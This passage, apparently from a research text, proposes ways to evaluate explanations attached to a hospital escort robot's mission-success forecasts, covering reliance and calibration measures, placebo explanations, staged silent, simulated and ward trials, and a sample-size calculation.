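| Forecast only | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Forecast with explanation A | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |
| Forecast with explanation B | 85% | 15% | 0.70 |

If half the missions are good, explanation A raises average reliance from 55% to 87.5%, while explanation B lowers it to 50%. A hospital should choose B, because doctors given A would rely on the robot in four out of five of the missions that will probably fail. A questionnaire about trust would probably favour A.

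The measure uses the chance of success rather than the result of a single mission, because a doctor who relies on a robot with a 90% chance of success has made a reasonable decision even if the mission fails. Researchers could also ask doctors to estimate the chance before they decide. If doctors say 90% for a group of missions of which 60% succeed, they overtrust the robot by 30 percentage points. Researchers couldn't tell this from reliance alone, since a doctor may use a robot with a 60% chance of success because everyone else is busy.

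Testing Miller's condition that the robot's ability must *cause* the trust requires one more comparison. Researchers could keep the chance of success fixed and change something irrelevant, such as the robot's voice or the colours of the plot. If reliance rises, part of it is unwarranted. They could also replace the LIME weights with equally long reasons that contain no useful information. If doctors judge the robot no better with the real weights than with this placebo, the explanation isn't helping, even if they like it.

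### A study of the whole architecture

To test the whole architecture, researchers would need to follow the same missions from the ward to the doctor's decision. They could do this in three stages, starting with the one that poses the least risk to patients.

In a silent trial, the robot escorts consenting patients with a member of staff close enough to step in. The system makes a forecast before each mission but doesn't show it to anyone, because staff who saw a warning might change the mission. The researchers record the forecast, the result, the patient's fatigue and any help from staff. The predictor should estimate the chance of success, which EASE's classifier doesn't do.

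Suppose the predictor gives each of 100 missions about a 90% chance of success, but only 78 succeed. If the forecasts were right, fewer than 84 successes would be unusual. The researchers would then run the model checker on the same 100 configurations. If it also gives about 90%, the model doesn't match what happens on the ward, but if it gives about 78%, the predictor doesn't reproduce the model's results. Grouping missions by forecast lets the researchers make this check without repeating one configuration hundreds of times, which would be too much to ask of a patient.

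In a decision experiment, doctors and nurses then make decisions about simulated missions. Some receive no forecast, some a forecast alone, some a forecast with LIME weights, and some a forecast with placebo reasons. The simulator determines what happens, so the researchers know each option's chance of success and can calculate D. They should also measure decision time and workload.

The missions need to include some that the predictor gets wrong. In EASE's test set, 13 of 195 predicted successes were wrong, so 30 predicted successes chosen at random would contain only two errors on average. The researchers could include ten errors instead and adjust for this when calculating overall results. They could then see whether an explanation helps staff notice an error or makes the wrong prediction more convincing.

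If the first two stages go well, the researchers could run a trial on the ward, comparing a forecast alone with a forecast and an explanation during real missions. They should randomly assign whole groups of staff to one condition or the other, rather than switch the same people between them. A doctor who learned from yesterday's explanation that a slow robot tends to fail would still know it when given only a forecast today, which would make the effect of the explanations harder to measure.

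Suppose 70% of missions succeed with the forecast alone, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. With the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

missions in each group, or 580 in total. At 20 missions a day, this would take about 29 working days. The real number would be higher because missions with the same staff tend to have similar results. Detecting an improvement of only five points would take more than four times as many missions.

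Staff could make more missions finish on time by hurrying patients, so the researchers would also need to record fatigue, falls, collisions and how often someone had to rescue a mission. In a further group, VAI could change the missions itself. Comparing this group with the one in which staff make the changes would show whether automatic adaptation helps patients.
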